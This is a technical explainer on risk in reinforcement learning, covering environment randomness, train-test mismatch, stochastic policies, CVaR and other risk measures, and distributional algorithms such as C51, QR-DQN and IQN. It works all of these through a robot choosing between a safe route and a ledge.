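# Sources of risk in reinforcement learning: environment randomness, train-test mismatch and stochastic policies

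## How the same policy produces different outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and most algorithms rank policies by their average reward. But a policy with a good average may still do very badly on individual runs, and it may do badly far more often outside its training environment. These failures can result from chance in the environment, differences between the training and operating environments, or chance in the policy's own choice of actions.

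### The Markov decision process

Most work on the subject describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent observes the environment's state (for a robot, perhaps its position and remaining battery charge) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier in the run.

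Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write an MDP as a list of six items: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function, the starting state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

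With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return.

A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) uses the more general kind of policy, which assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. The agent draws its action from that distribution, and the policy is stochastic if more than one action has a nonzero probability.

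Now suppose that training is over and the policy no longer changes. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s′|s, a) for the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. The probability of any particular run is a product of such terms:

Pr(run) = π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Unless every factor is 0 or 1, more than one run is possible, and different runs can bring different returns, so the return is a random variable even though the policy is fixed. The return distribution gives the probability of each return the policy may collect. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the mean of this distribution, called the expected return. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) contrasts environments without noise, where every repetition of a policy gives exactly the same return, with noisy ones, where each policy has a distribution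 of returns.

Two policies can have almost the same mean return but quite different distributions of returns. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) shows this in a small grid world where an agent can take a short route along a cliff edge or a safer detour, and sometimes moves in a random direction. One policy came from REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that maximises the mean, and the other from a method that compares whole distributions. Their mean returns were 0.484 and 0.479 respectively, but the REINFORCE policy fell off the cliff more often.

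### Where the variation comes from

Environment randomness belongs to the P terms of the product. It remains even when the agent knows every transition probability exactly, and is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of Tetris, where the shape of each new piece is random however well the player knows the game. Some environment randomness looks like a mistake by the agent. In *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for random environments, the environment can, with some probability, carry out a different action from the one the agent intended. The error then counts as part of P, because the policy chose correctly.

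Train-test mismatch means that the P of training and the P of operation are different functions. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (2021) considers a training MDP and a testing MDP that differ only in the environment model. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) moves driving policies from the simulator CARLA to a real vehicle, where the same control command produces different motion because the wheelbase, steering ratio, actuator delay and contact between tyre and road differ. Better engineering cannot remove the problem altogether. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), no simulator is perfect, and a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Such exploitation is the more worrying problem, because training can push a policy towards the situations in which the simulator is wrong. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested a simulation-trained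 agent first on a system with real-world inputs and then on the full real-world system, and concluded that the agent did not transfer effectively. Mismatch can also arise later. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, lists hardware degradation among the causes of mismatch.

Train-test mismatch can change the return without making it vary from run to run. If both environments and the policy are deterministic, every test run gives the same return, but it differs from the return in training. Mismatch is also distinct from model uncertainty (often called epistemic uncertainty), which is not knowing which environment one is in. Rigter (2022) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that more data can reduce model uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A designer can be unsure about the operating environment and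 still have trained in the right one, or can be confident but wrong and have no uncertainty to signal the mismatch.

The remaining source is the policy itself, through the π terms. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) notes that two widely used training algorithms, PPO and SAC, produce stochastic policies, in which the agent draws each action from a distribution. Other agents follow a fixed rule most of the time and occasionally try a random action to explore. Godbout and Durand call the risk from the policy "internal risk" and the risk from the environment "external risk", and they restrict their analysis to deterministic policies to keep the two separate. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses "aleatoric" for randomness from the environment and the policy together, so a reader who meets that word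 in a paper has to check which sources of randomness it covers.

### A wide route and a narrow one

Suppose a robot has to cross a building and can take either of two routes. The wide route is slow but safe, and its return is always 5. The narrow route runs along a ledge, and its return is 10 if the robot gets across and −50 if it falls. Researchers often build test problems on this pattern. For instance, *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses three small environments in which the best behaviour depends on whether the objective includes only the mean return or also risk.

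Two things can make the robot fall. The floor of the narrow route makes it slip with probability p, which is environment randomness. And the robot's policy is stochastic: with probability ε it picks a wrong step. (On the wide route there is room for a wrong step, so nothing happens.) The two events are independent, and the robot stays up only if it avoids both, so

probability of a fall = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − ε).

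In training, p = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, so the robot falls with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494, about one crossing in twenty. The mean return of the narrow route is 0.9506 × 10 + 0.0494 × (−50), or about 7.04. This is more than 5, so an agent that maximises its expected return in training learns to take the narrow route.

If q is the probability of a fall, the narrow route's mean return is 10 − 60q. The route becomes the wrong choice when this drops below 5, which happens once q exceeds 1/12, or about 0.083. A change in either the floor or the policy can be enough on its own. With the training policy, the threshold is crossed when p exceeds about 0.055, and with the training floor, when ε exceeds about 0.065. Such small absolute changes are enough because a fall lowers the mean return by 60. The table shows the training case and two changes that go well past the threshold.

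| Case | p | ε | Probability of a fall | Mean return, narrow route | Route with the higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0494 | 7.04 | Narrow |
| More random policy, same floor | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.118 | 2.92 | Wide |
| Same policy, slippery test floor | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.224 | −3.44 | Wide |

The last row shows a train-test mismatch. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) measures such a mismatch as the performance score in simulation minus the same score in the real environment. With mean return as the score, the gap is 7.04 − (−3.44), or about 10.5, for the narrow route and zero for the wide route. The training data would not have revealed the difference, since the robot never crossed the slippery floor during training.

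Counting falls doesn't show whether they come from randomness in the policy or in the environment. A robot that falls in 11.8% of its crossings might often take random steps on a dry floor or rarely take them on a wet one, and the return distribution would be the same. The repairs would differ, because a designer can turn off the random steps but can't control whether the floor is wet.

### Turning a distribution into one number

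To choose between the routes, the agent needs a risk measure, a rule that ranks policies by turning each one's return distribution into a single number. The most familiar is the mean, which is risk-neutral. Others give more weight to bad outcomes. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) collects several of these, and the most risk-averse depends only on the worst possible outcome. Under that measure, the narrow route is worth −50 if there is any chance of a fall, even one in a billion.

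Penalising variance can favour a route that pays less in every run. One version of the mean-variance criterion subtracts the mean from half the variance and prefers the lowest score. A third route that paid 6 or 20 with equal chance would beat the wide route in every run. Its variance would be 49 and its mean 13, giving a score of 24.5 − 13 = 11.5. The criterion would still select the wide route, which scores −5. Rigter makes the general point that improving every possible outcome can still make the mean-variance score worse.

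Another candidate is value at risk (VaR). At level α, it is the smallest return z such that the policy collects z or less with probability at least α. For the narrow route in training, VaR at level 0.1 is 10, the return of a successful crossing, because only 4.94% of runs end in a fall and the 10th percentile is therefore a success. VaR would still be 10 if the penalty for a fall were 5,000 instead of 50, which is a serious defect in a measure meant to guard against disasters.

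Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs this defect by averaging over the whole of the bad tail. Godbout and Durand, who note its standing in banking regulation, define it as the average of the VaR over all levels up to α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du

In words, it is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the narrow route in training, at α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of all the falls, with probability 0.0494, and enough successful crossings to make up the remaining 0.0506. The average is

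(0.0494 × (−50) + 0.0506 × 10) / 0.1 ≈ −19.6.

The wide route always returns 5, so its CVaR is 5 at every level. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 therefore takes the wide route, even though it has the same training data as the other agent, which takes the ledge.

This calculation is easy to get wrong because only some of the successful crossings belong in the worst tenth, even though they all have the same return. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as CVaR splitting the "atom" of probability at the VaR. *R2L* (2025) uses a shorter definition of CVaR, the mean of all returns no greater than the VaR. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but not here, where the VaR is 10 and no return exceeds it. The shorter definition would therefore average all the runs and give 7.04, the ordinary mean, which puts no extra weight on bad outcomes.

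The numbering of the levels also varies between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) wrote about investment portfolio losses and used a probability level β that counts from the other end, so their 0.9 corresponds to an α of 0.1. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) also uses a confidence level β and considers the tail beyond it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses α for the worst fraction but applies it to costs, where high values are bad. From here on, α is always the fraction of returns, starting from the worst, that enters the average. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and a smaller α means more caution. In the example, CVaR in training is higher for the narrow route when α is above about 0.59 and higher for the wide route when α is below that.

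### The choice when the test floor is unknown

Both agents chose their routes using only the training floor. If the robot then has to work on the slippery one, the agent that maximised CVaR at level 0.1 turns out to have chosen well, although its calculation contained no information about that floor. This may be luck, or it may be because CVaR is also a mean under altered probabilities. When nobody knows the test floor, the designer has to choose between maximising the CVaR of the training returns and two objectives that account for other floors directly. The first is the mean return on the worst of the floors that seem possible. It requires no view on which floor is likely, but one implausible floor in the list can determine which route the agent takes. The second is the mean return averaged over the possible floors, weighted by how likely each is believed to be, which requires somebody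 to supply those probabilities.

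## Telling the three sources of risk apart

The three objectives respond to different risks. The CVaR of the training returns reflects everything that made those returns vary, including both the floor and the robot's own wrong steps. The other two objectives average over this variation and respond only to uncertainty about which floor the robot will meet. To choose among them, a designer needs to know how much each source contributes to the spread in returns, but researchers disagree even about what the sources are.

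### Two classes or three

Rigter divides uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) makes the same distinction for an automated taxi. The day's unknown traffic is epistemic, and the delays at traffic lights and pedestrian crossings are aleatoric. Neither scheme includes the risk from a policy that picks its actions at random. This omission doesn't matter when the policy is deterministic, but on the training floor of the two-route example, the robot takes a wrong step more often (3% of crossings) than it slips (2%).

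Other papers, including *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also class the policy's randomness as aleatoric. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) adds the variation that a changing policy causes during training. Many algorithms adjust their predictions towards targets that are estimates of future return. As the policy improves, it exploits small errors in those estimates, so the targets shift unpredictably even in a deterministic environment. This variation comes from the training process and stops when the policy stops changing.

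Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2018), in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, distinguish randomness in the policy from randomness in the environment because the agent can change only the policy. Suppose an action has led to returns of 0 and 20 equally often. If a coin flip in the environment decided between them, the agent can expect only 10 on average. If the agent's own later choices decided, it can learn to choose better and get 20 every time. Variation in returns that comes from the policy is therefore a reason for optimism, and their agents favour actions whose return distributions extend to high values.

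Moerland and colleagues used only deterministic environments, so that all the spread came from the policy. They removed the random slipping from FrozenLake, a standard grid-world task. In a chain of 100 steps where only one sequence of actions earns a reward, their agents found the sequence, while an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions learned nothing in the longer chains. This doesn't show that an agent can tell the two kinds of spread apart, since only one kind was present, and Moerland and colleagues leave that to future work.

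The word "internal" can also confuse readers. Rigter uses "internal uncertainty" to mean chance in the environment, whereas Godbout and Durand use "internal risk" to mean the part of the risk that comes from the policy.

### What a designer can do about each source

You can tell the sources apart more reliably by asking three practical questions than by going by their labels. The table lists model uncertainty and train-test mismatch in separate rows because either can occur without the other.

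| Source | Does more data shrink it? | Can the agent switch it off? | Does it average out over many runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment randomness | No | No | Yes |
| Model uncertainty | Yes, if the data come from the operating environment | No | No, if the environment stays the same |
| Train-test mismatch | Not if the data come from training | No | No |
| Stochastic policy | No | Yes | Yes |

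A robot can avoid the randomness of a slippery floor by taking a wider route. Data from the operating environment can reveal a train-test mismatch, but somebody still has to retrain the policy. An agent that switches off the randomness in its own policy during training also stops exploring.

The share of risk from each source changes during training. *RACER* (2024), which presents a method for learning to drive fast with fewer crashes, attributes catastrophic failures during training mainly to epistemic uncertainty, because the robot hasn't yet learned where it might fail. Aleatoric uncertainty dominates once the policy has converged, but only in the environment where it converged. Moving the policy to another environment brings back epistemic uncertainty.

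### Splitting the variance

Suppose the designer believes that the test floor is slippery (p = 0.20) with probability 0.2 and otherwise the same as in training (p = 0.02). The robot keeps its ε of 0.03. Write R for the return of one crossing by the narrow route and M for the floor. The deviation of R from its overall mean has two parts:

R − E[R] = (R − E[R|M]) + (E[R|M] − E[R])

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance. The cross term vanishes, because the first bracket averages zero on each floor, and the law of total variance remains:

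Var(R) = E[Var(R|M)] + Var(E[R|M])

The first term is the average spread of returns when the floor is known. The second is the spread between the floors' mean returns, which comes from not knowing the floor.

The two possible returns lie 60 apart, so a crossing with fall probability q has variance 3600q(1 − q). The variance is about 169 on the training floor and 626 on the slippery one, and the weighted average is 260.4. The mean returns on the two floors, 7.04 and −3.44, differ by 10.48. This difference adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 10.48² ≈ 17.6, which brings the total variance to about 278.

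Ignorance of the floor makes up only 6% of that variance, so it matters little for a single crossing. But the variance of the average return over n crossings of the same floor is 17.6 + 260.4/n. After 100 crossings it has fallen to 20.2, and ignorance of the floor accounts for 87% of it. Rigter makes the related point that judging a policy by its expected return in the worst environment is natural when the policy runs many times, because fluctuations between runs then average out. If the floor is redrawn before every crossing, the entire variance of 278 averages out, and the floor counts as environment randomness.

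On average, more data shrinks the floor's contribution from 17.6, but some observations increase it. After 20 crossings without a fall, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the slippery floor from 20% to about 0.4%, and the contribution drops to about 0.5. A fall on the first crossing would instead raise the probability to 53% and the contribution to 27.3.

*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls the distribution behind the second term the "value distribution". Each sample from it is the mean return in a randomly drawn environment, averaged over all chance within that environment. For the narrow route, the value distribution consists of 7.04 with probability 0.8 and −3.44 with probability 0.2, while the return distribution contains only 10 and −50.

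### Why the shares depend on the order

The same law can split the variance on the training floor, about 169, between the policy and the floor. Conditioning on whether the robot takes a wrong step gives the policy's share, and the rest is attributed to the floor. Conditioning on whether the robot slips instead gives the floor's share first, and the resulting split is slightly different.

| Source conditioned on first | Policy's share | Floor's share |
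|---|---|---|
| Policy | 100.6 | 68.4 |
| Floor | 102.7 | 66.4 |

The order matters because the two sources interact rather than simply adding up. A wrong step and a slip each change the outcome only if the other doesn't happen. This overlap has variance 3600 × p(1 − p) × ε(1 − ε), or about 2.1, and it always goes to the source that comes second. On the slippery floor the overlap grows to 16.8, and the policy's share is 67.0 or 83.8 of a total of 626, depending on the order. So the same policy with the same ε accounts for between 11% and 13% of the variance on the slippery floor and about 60% on the other.

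Time offers one way of choosing an order, since the agent acts before the environment responds. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the environment as a second player called "nature" and decompose the return of each run:

return = average return + skill + luck

Skill is the sum of the effects of the agent's actions, each measured as the expected return after the action minus the expected return before it. Luck is the same sum for nature's moves. On the training floor, a correct step raises the expected return from 7.04 to 8.8, and a slip then lowers it to −50, so the run has a skill of 1.8 and a luck of −58.8. A fall caused by a wrong step has the same return, but its skill is −57.0 and its luck is zero. The variances of skill and luck, 100.6 and 68.4, are those of the policy-first order. The term "skill" is loose, since it includes wrong steps that the robot takes at random.

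Computing the decomposition requires the probability of each environment transition. Pan and Schölkopf therefore train a second model of the transitions, which adds its own errors.

Another solution is to average over the orders, as the Shapley value from cooperative game theory does. This attributes 101.6 to the policy and 67.4 to the floor. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to credit individual actions. It tests them in a 100-step task where the first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides an early reward, whatever the agent does. An agent that takes the correct last action can expect about twice as much reward on the skill branch, but learning methods that couldn't assign credit over the long delay learned to choose the luck branch.

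None of these shares equals the drop in variance from removing that source. Setting ε to zero, which removes the wrong steps, lowers the variance on the training floor from 169 to 70.6, a reduction of 98.5. That is less than the policy's share under either order, because removing the wrong steps also changes how often the floor affects the outcome.

### Estimating the split

In a simulator, a random seed fixes the sequence of chance events. If the environment and the policy have separate seeds, a designer can hold the environment's seed fixed, vary the policy's, and measure the variance of the returns. One environment seed isn't enough, because the variance is zero on the 2% of seeds that contain a slip, where every run ends in a fall, and 104.8 on all the others. Averaging over many environment seeds gives 102.7 for the policy. Swapping the roles of the two seeds gives 68.4 for the floor.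 These two results add up to about 171, more than the whole variance, because both include the overlap between the two sources.

The method has limits outside toy problems. A real building has no random seed, and in a longer task, a different action can change how many random numbers the environment uses, so that from then on the same seed no longer produces the same events.

Learning agents need an estimate that doesn't depend on replaying the world. A distributional agent learns the return distribution instead of only its mean, for example with a neural network that outputs quantiles (the return's 10th percentile, its 20th and so on). Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the quantiles of several such networks, each standing for one hypothesis that fits the data:

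epistemic variance = average over quantiles of (variance across networks)

aleatoric variance = variance across quantiles of (average over networks)

The epistemic and aleatoric parts add up to the total variance over all networks and quantiles. With only two networks, one can estimate the epistemic part as half the mean squared difference between their quantiles, and the aleatoric part as the covariance of their quantiles.

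This also uses the law of total variance, but it conditions on the quantile instead of the network, which can change the split considerably. Suppose 80% of the networks have learned the training floor's return distribution exactly and 20% have learned the slippery floor's. All of them predict falls for the worst 4.94% of outcomes and successes for the best 77.6%. For the 17.46% in between, 80% of the networks predict 10 and 20% predict −50, which gives a variance of 576. The epistemic part is then 0.1746 × 576 ≈ 100.6 (equal to the policy's share only by coincidence), and the aleatoric part is 177.4. Conditioning on the floor split the same total of 278 into an epistemic part of 17.6 and an aleatoric part of 260.4.

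Both splits are correct. The 17.6 measures uncertainty about the mean return, and the 100.6 measures uncertainty about the whole distribution. Clements and colleagues have a good reason for their order. The quantiles of an untrained network may spread widely only because it has not been trained on any data, and the other order would count that spread as chance. With their formulas, all the variance is epistemic when there are no data. But a designer who wants to know how far the mean return might be off needs the 17.6.

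They tested the estimators in a small grid world much like the two-route example. A route along a ledge has a mean return of 4.8, with a 5% chance that wind knocks the agent off, and a safe route always returns 4. A standard distributional agent fell most often, partly because it took the ledge and partly because it explored with random actions. An agent that used the epistemic estimate to direct its exploration fell only because it chose the ledge. Adding a penalty on the aleatoric estimate led agents to take the safe route. Agents that computed this estimate from the covariance fell less during learning than those that used the spread of a single set of quantiles, which overstates the aleatoric part.

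That comparison separates falls caused by the policy from falls caused by the wind only because the agents differed. The formulas have no term for the policy. In this algorithm, the learning target is calculated as if the agent will next take the action it rates best, so exploratory wrong steps don't appear in the estimate. An algorithm that evaluates a stochastic policy as it really acts would include those steps but wouldn't separate them from the effects of the wind. Clements and colleagues also point out that, because the networks learn from estimated targets, the epistemic term measures uncertainty about one step ahead, not about the total return.

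Disagreement between networks is an imperfect measure of ignorance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case in which all the networks start out identical. The networks then agree perfectly, so the epistemic estimate is zero even if every prediction is wrong. To correct for this, the paper adds the squared distance between the average prediction and the learning target. However, when the target comes from a single transition, that distance also includes the randomness of the transition.

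The corrected estimate still helped decide which past experiences an agent should learn from again. In a test with five options of equal mean reward but unequal noise, a standard method that replays experiences with large prediction errors kept returning to the noisiest option. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues divided the epistemic estimate by the aleatoric one, which favoured the less noisy options and gave more accurate predictions. Their method also had a higher median score than the alternatives across 57 Atari games, though with only three training seeds.

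*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the split of Clements and colleagues to a larger ensemble, on the grounds that plain ensemble estimates usually mix the two kinds of uncertainty. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that the uncertainty estimates of a common type of ensemble narrow as data accumulate. This raises a more basic doubt about those estimates, because epistemic uncertainty by definition narrows with more data.

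### Borderline cases

Some randomness exists only from the agent's point of view. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (*Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, 2019) mention the intentions of other agents, which a driver cannot observe. Their traffic simulator randomly assigns every other car one of three behaviours when it appears: yielding, ignoring the learning car or accelerating. The learning car receives only positions, headings and speeds, so whether the car ahead will yield looks like chance, although the simulator settled it before the two cars met.

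More training runs don't remove this kind of uncertainty, but a better sensor or a memory of the other car's recent moves can. Suppose the building's floor is slippery on one day in five. Without a moisture sensor, the robot does slightly better by always taking the wide route, which averages 5.00, than the narrow one, which averages 4.94. With a sensor, it can take the narrow route on dry days and the wide one on slippery days, for an average of 6.63. The weather is as random as before, but the robot gains 1.63 per crossing. Calling the uncertainty about the floor "irreducible" would hide the fact that a cheap sensor can provide this gain.

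A random starting state is environment randomness that the agent sees before it acts. It widens the distribution of returns over all starts but not the distribution from any given start, and the law of total variance separates the two in the same way as for the floor. The same question comes up at every later step, whenever the agent moves into a visibly better or worse state. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, propose to count only surprises in the reward itself as risk. They use the Doob decomposition, a standard result on random processes:

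return = expected return + predictable part + chaotic part

The chaotic part is the sum of the differences between each reward and the reward expected from the current state and action. The predictable part is the sum of the differences between those expectations and what the agent would have expected at the start.

In one example, the environment switches at random between two states, whatever the agent does. One policy earns 2 in the first state and 10 in the second. The other earns 4 and 8, plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². Both average 6 per step, with variances of 16 and 4 + σ². Ordinary variance therefore ranks the first policy as riskier whenever σ² is below 12, even though that policy never earns less than 2 per step and the noise can make the other's reward arbitrarily low. The chaotic part has zero variance under the first policy. In a portfolio problem, raising the penalty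 on ordinary variance made the agent hold less of both the risky and the risk-free asset, while the penalty on the chaotic part reduced only the risky holding.

The approach suits investment better than the robot, because the result depends on when the reward arrives. If the −50 comes at the moment of the slip, the chaotic part has a variance of 68.4 on the training floor, the same as luck. If the slip first puts the robot into a "falling" state and the −50 follows one step later, the reward is certain given the state and the chaotic variance is zero, even though the fall is just as bad. Pan and Schölkopf's luck term avoids this problem because it depends on the expected future return of the new state.

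### The gap between training and deployment

Variance measures spread around a mean, so it can miss a train-test mismatch that moves the mean. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) instead defines the loss of an action as the value of the best available action minus the value of the one taken, and adds up these losses over a run. The "rational risk gap" is the expected total in deployment minus the average total over the training episodes. Suppose the robot's only decision is the route and the random steps stay in place. In training the narrow route is the best choice, so the loss is zero. On the slippery floor the robot still takes that route, and its loss is 5 − (−3.44) = 8.44. Since the training loss is zero, the gap is also 8.44.

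Qian and colleagues split the gap into an extrinsic part, caused by differences between the environments, and an intrinsic part, caused by the learner's failure to generalise from the episodes it saw. They prove an upper bound on each. For a run of H steps, the extrinsic part is at most

L₁H · W(starting states) + L₁(L₂ + 1)H² · W(transitions)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn the training distribution into the deployment distribution. The constants L₁ and L₂ limit how sharply values and state distributions can change. A difference in the transitions can do more damage in long runs because its term grows with the square of H. The bound on the intrinsic part rises with the number of actions and the flexibility of the learner's value functions, and one of its terms shrinks with more training episodes. More training in the same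 environment does not reduce the extrinsic bound.

The experiments used DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm, in two small grid worlds. During training, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one at rates from 0% to 70%, and in deployment it never did. The gap grew with the rate, as the theory predicts. But a higher rate also makes the training data noisier, so part of the growth may be intrinsic, and the bounds give only upper limits, not how much of the gap comes from each source. The agent also moved from a noisy training environment to a calm one, the opposite of the robot on the slippery floor.

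The gap also varied between training runs. In the Taxi environment, it averaged 35.3 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 22.9. A penalty on large network weights lowered the average to 15.1 and the standard deviation to 5.7. Differences between training seeds do not fit neatly into any of the three sources. The seed affects the policy only during training, and every later episode uses that same policy, so averaging over episodes can't remove the seed's effect. A developer can train several policies and keep the best, but a user who receives only one cannot tell from its returns whether its seed was lucky.

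## The case for judging a policy by the tail of its returns

A designer who can't measure each source of risk separately may still be able to guard against all of them at once. A bad run ends in a low return whatever caused it, so ranking policies by their lowest returns penalises failures caused by slippery floors as well as those caused by wrong steps. Ranking by CVaR can also offer protection in an unfamiliar environment, because CVaR equals the worst mean return that can result from a limited change in the probabilities of the training runs, and moving to a different environment is often such a change. On this view, one number calculated from the training returns covers environment randomness, the policy's own randomness and train-test mismatch.

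The view is also cheap to put into practice. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* keeps an existing learning algorithm and changes only how the agent chooses actions. It ranks each action by a weighted sum:

score = w × mean return + (1 − w) × tail measure

CVaR can serve as the tail measure, usually at a level of 0.1 or below. On the training floor of the two-route example, the narrow route has a mean of 7.04 and a CVaR at level 0.1 of −19.6. If policies are judged by a weighted average of mean and CVaR, the narrow route beats the wide route, which always returns 5, only when the mean gets more than about 92% of the weight. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) applies CVaR to Monte-Carlo tree search, in which an agent plans by simulating possible futures.

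### From an average to a whole distribution

The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state on. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation, on which many learning algorithms rely:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a)] + γ E[Q(S′, A′)]

Q(s, a) is the mean return after taking action a in state s, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The equation lets an agent improve its estimate for one state by using its estimate for the next, without waiting for the run to end. Bellemare and colleagues remove the averages:

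Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

Z is the random return itself, and =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The randomness in this distributional Bellman equation comes from the reward, the next state and action, and the return after that. A stochastic policy therefore contributes to the spread of returns through the next action, A′. The equation has no term for uncertainty about which environment the agent is in.

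Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, an agent can start from any guess and converge to the true return distribution by repeatedly applying the distributional Bellman equation. Each application multiplies the largest error, measured by the Wasserstein distance, by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 applications remove more than 90% of the initial error.

The proof doesn't cover an agent that changes its policy as it learns. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 or −1 with equal chance. The means are equal, so an agent that maximises the mean may switch between them forever, depending on how it breaks ties. Its estimate of the mean stays correct, but the distribution it predicts for the preceding state keeps changing. This instability is a problem for an agent that relies on the tail, though it is harmless if the agent uses only the mean.

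### One update with fixed return values

The C51 algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues approximates Z by 51 fixed return values and learns a probability for each. On Atari games the values ran from −10 to 10. A coarser grid of −50, −40 and so on up to 10 is enough to follow one update by hand. Suppose, for this calculation only, that γ is 0.9 and that the narrow route takes two steps. The robot moves onto the ledge for a reward of 0, and then either gets across or falls. For a robot on the ledge, the network currently predicts −50 with probability 0.05 and 10 with probability 0.95. After the robot has stepped onto the ledge, the update runs as follows:

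1. Find the next action with the highest mean and take its predicted distribution. Here the only action is to keep walking.
2. Multiply each return by γ and add the observed reward. The returns become −45 and 9.
3. Move the probabilities back to the grid, since neither return lies on it. Each probability goes to the two neighbouring grid values, with more going to the nearer one. The 0.05 at −45 splits equally between −50 and −40. Of the 0.95 at 9, 0.855 goes to 10 and 0.095 to 0.
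4. Adjust the network so that its prediction for stepping onto the ledge moves closer to this new distribution.

The third step keeps the mean at 6.3 but increases the variance from 138.5 to 148.3. It also lowers the CVaR at level 0.1 from −18 to −22.5, although the ledge has not changed. A finer grid reduces the error. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) note in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, C51 keeps the mean correct but overestimates the variance.

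### One update with quantiles

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the arrangement. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. The network outputs N returns θ₁ to θ_N, each with probability 1/N, and θᵢ estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/2N. The first two steps of the update are the same as in C51, but no grid is needed, so the third step disappears. The agent compares each target return y with each of its current quantiles and adjusts them:

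θᵢ ← θᵢ + k (τᵢ − 1[y < θᵢ])

Here k is a small step size, and 1[y < θᵢ] is 1 if the target lies below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Take the quantile at level 0.05. A target below it moves it down by 0.95k, and any other target moves it up by 0.05k. The movements balance when 5% of the targets lie below the quantile, which is the definition of the 5th percentile. (QR-DQN itself uses a smoothed version of this rule.)

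Dabney and colleagues tested a tabular version of the method in a windy grid world where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. After 10,000 training episodes with 32 quantiles, the learned distribution was close to the one they measured in 1,000 separate runs. Those runs used the training environment, so they confirm that the method can learn the distribution but don't show whether that distribution would hold in other environments.

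The agent estimates CVaR at level α by averaging the lowest fraction α of its quantiles. QR-DQN used 200 quantiles on Atari games, and the lowest 20 would give CVaR at level 0.1. On the training floor, ten of those 20 would be −50 and the other ten 10, for an average of −20, close to the exact −19.6. With only ten quantiles, the lowest one sits at level 0.05, just above the fall probability of 0.0494, so its correct value is 10. The estimated CVaR is then also 10, which completely misses the risk of falling from the ledge.

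The implicit quantile network (IQN) of Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues takes any level τ between 0 and 1 as an input and outputs the return at that level, so it needs no fixed set of levels. During training, the algorithm draws the levels at random. To act on the CVaR at level α, the agent draws levels only between 0 and α and averages the outputs. With the 32 draws that Dabney and colleagues used, a perfectly trained network would give the narrow route an average of −19.6 with a standard deviation of 5.3, which is accurate enough for the agent to prefer the wide route. However, choosing every action by the CVaR of its own remaining return does not necessarily maximise the CVaR of the whole run.

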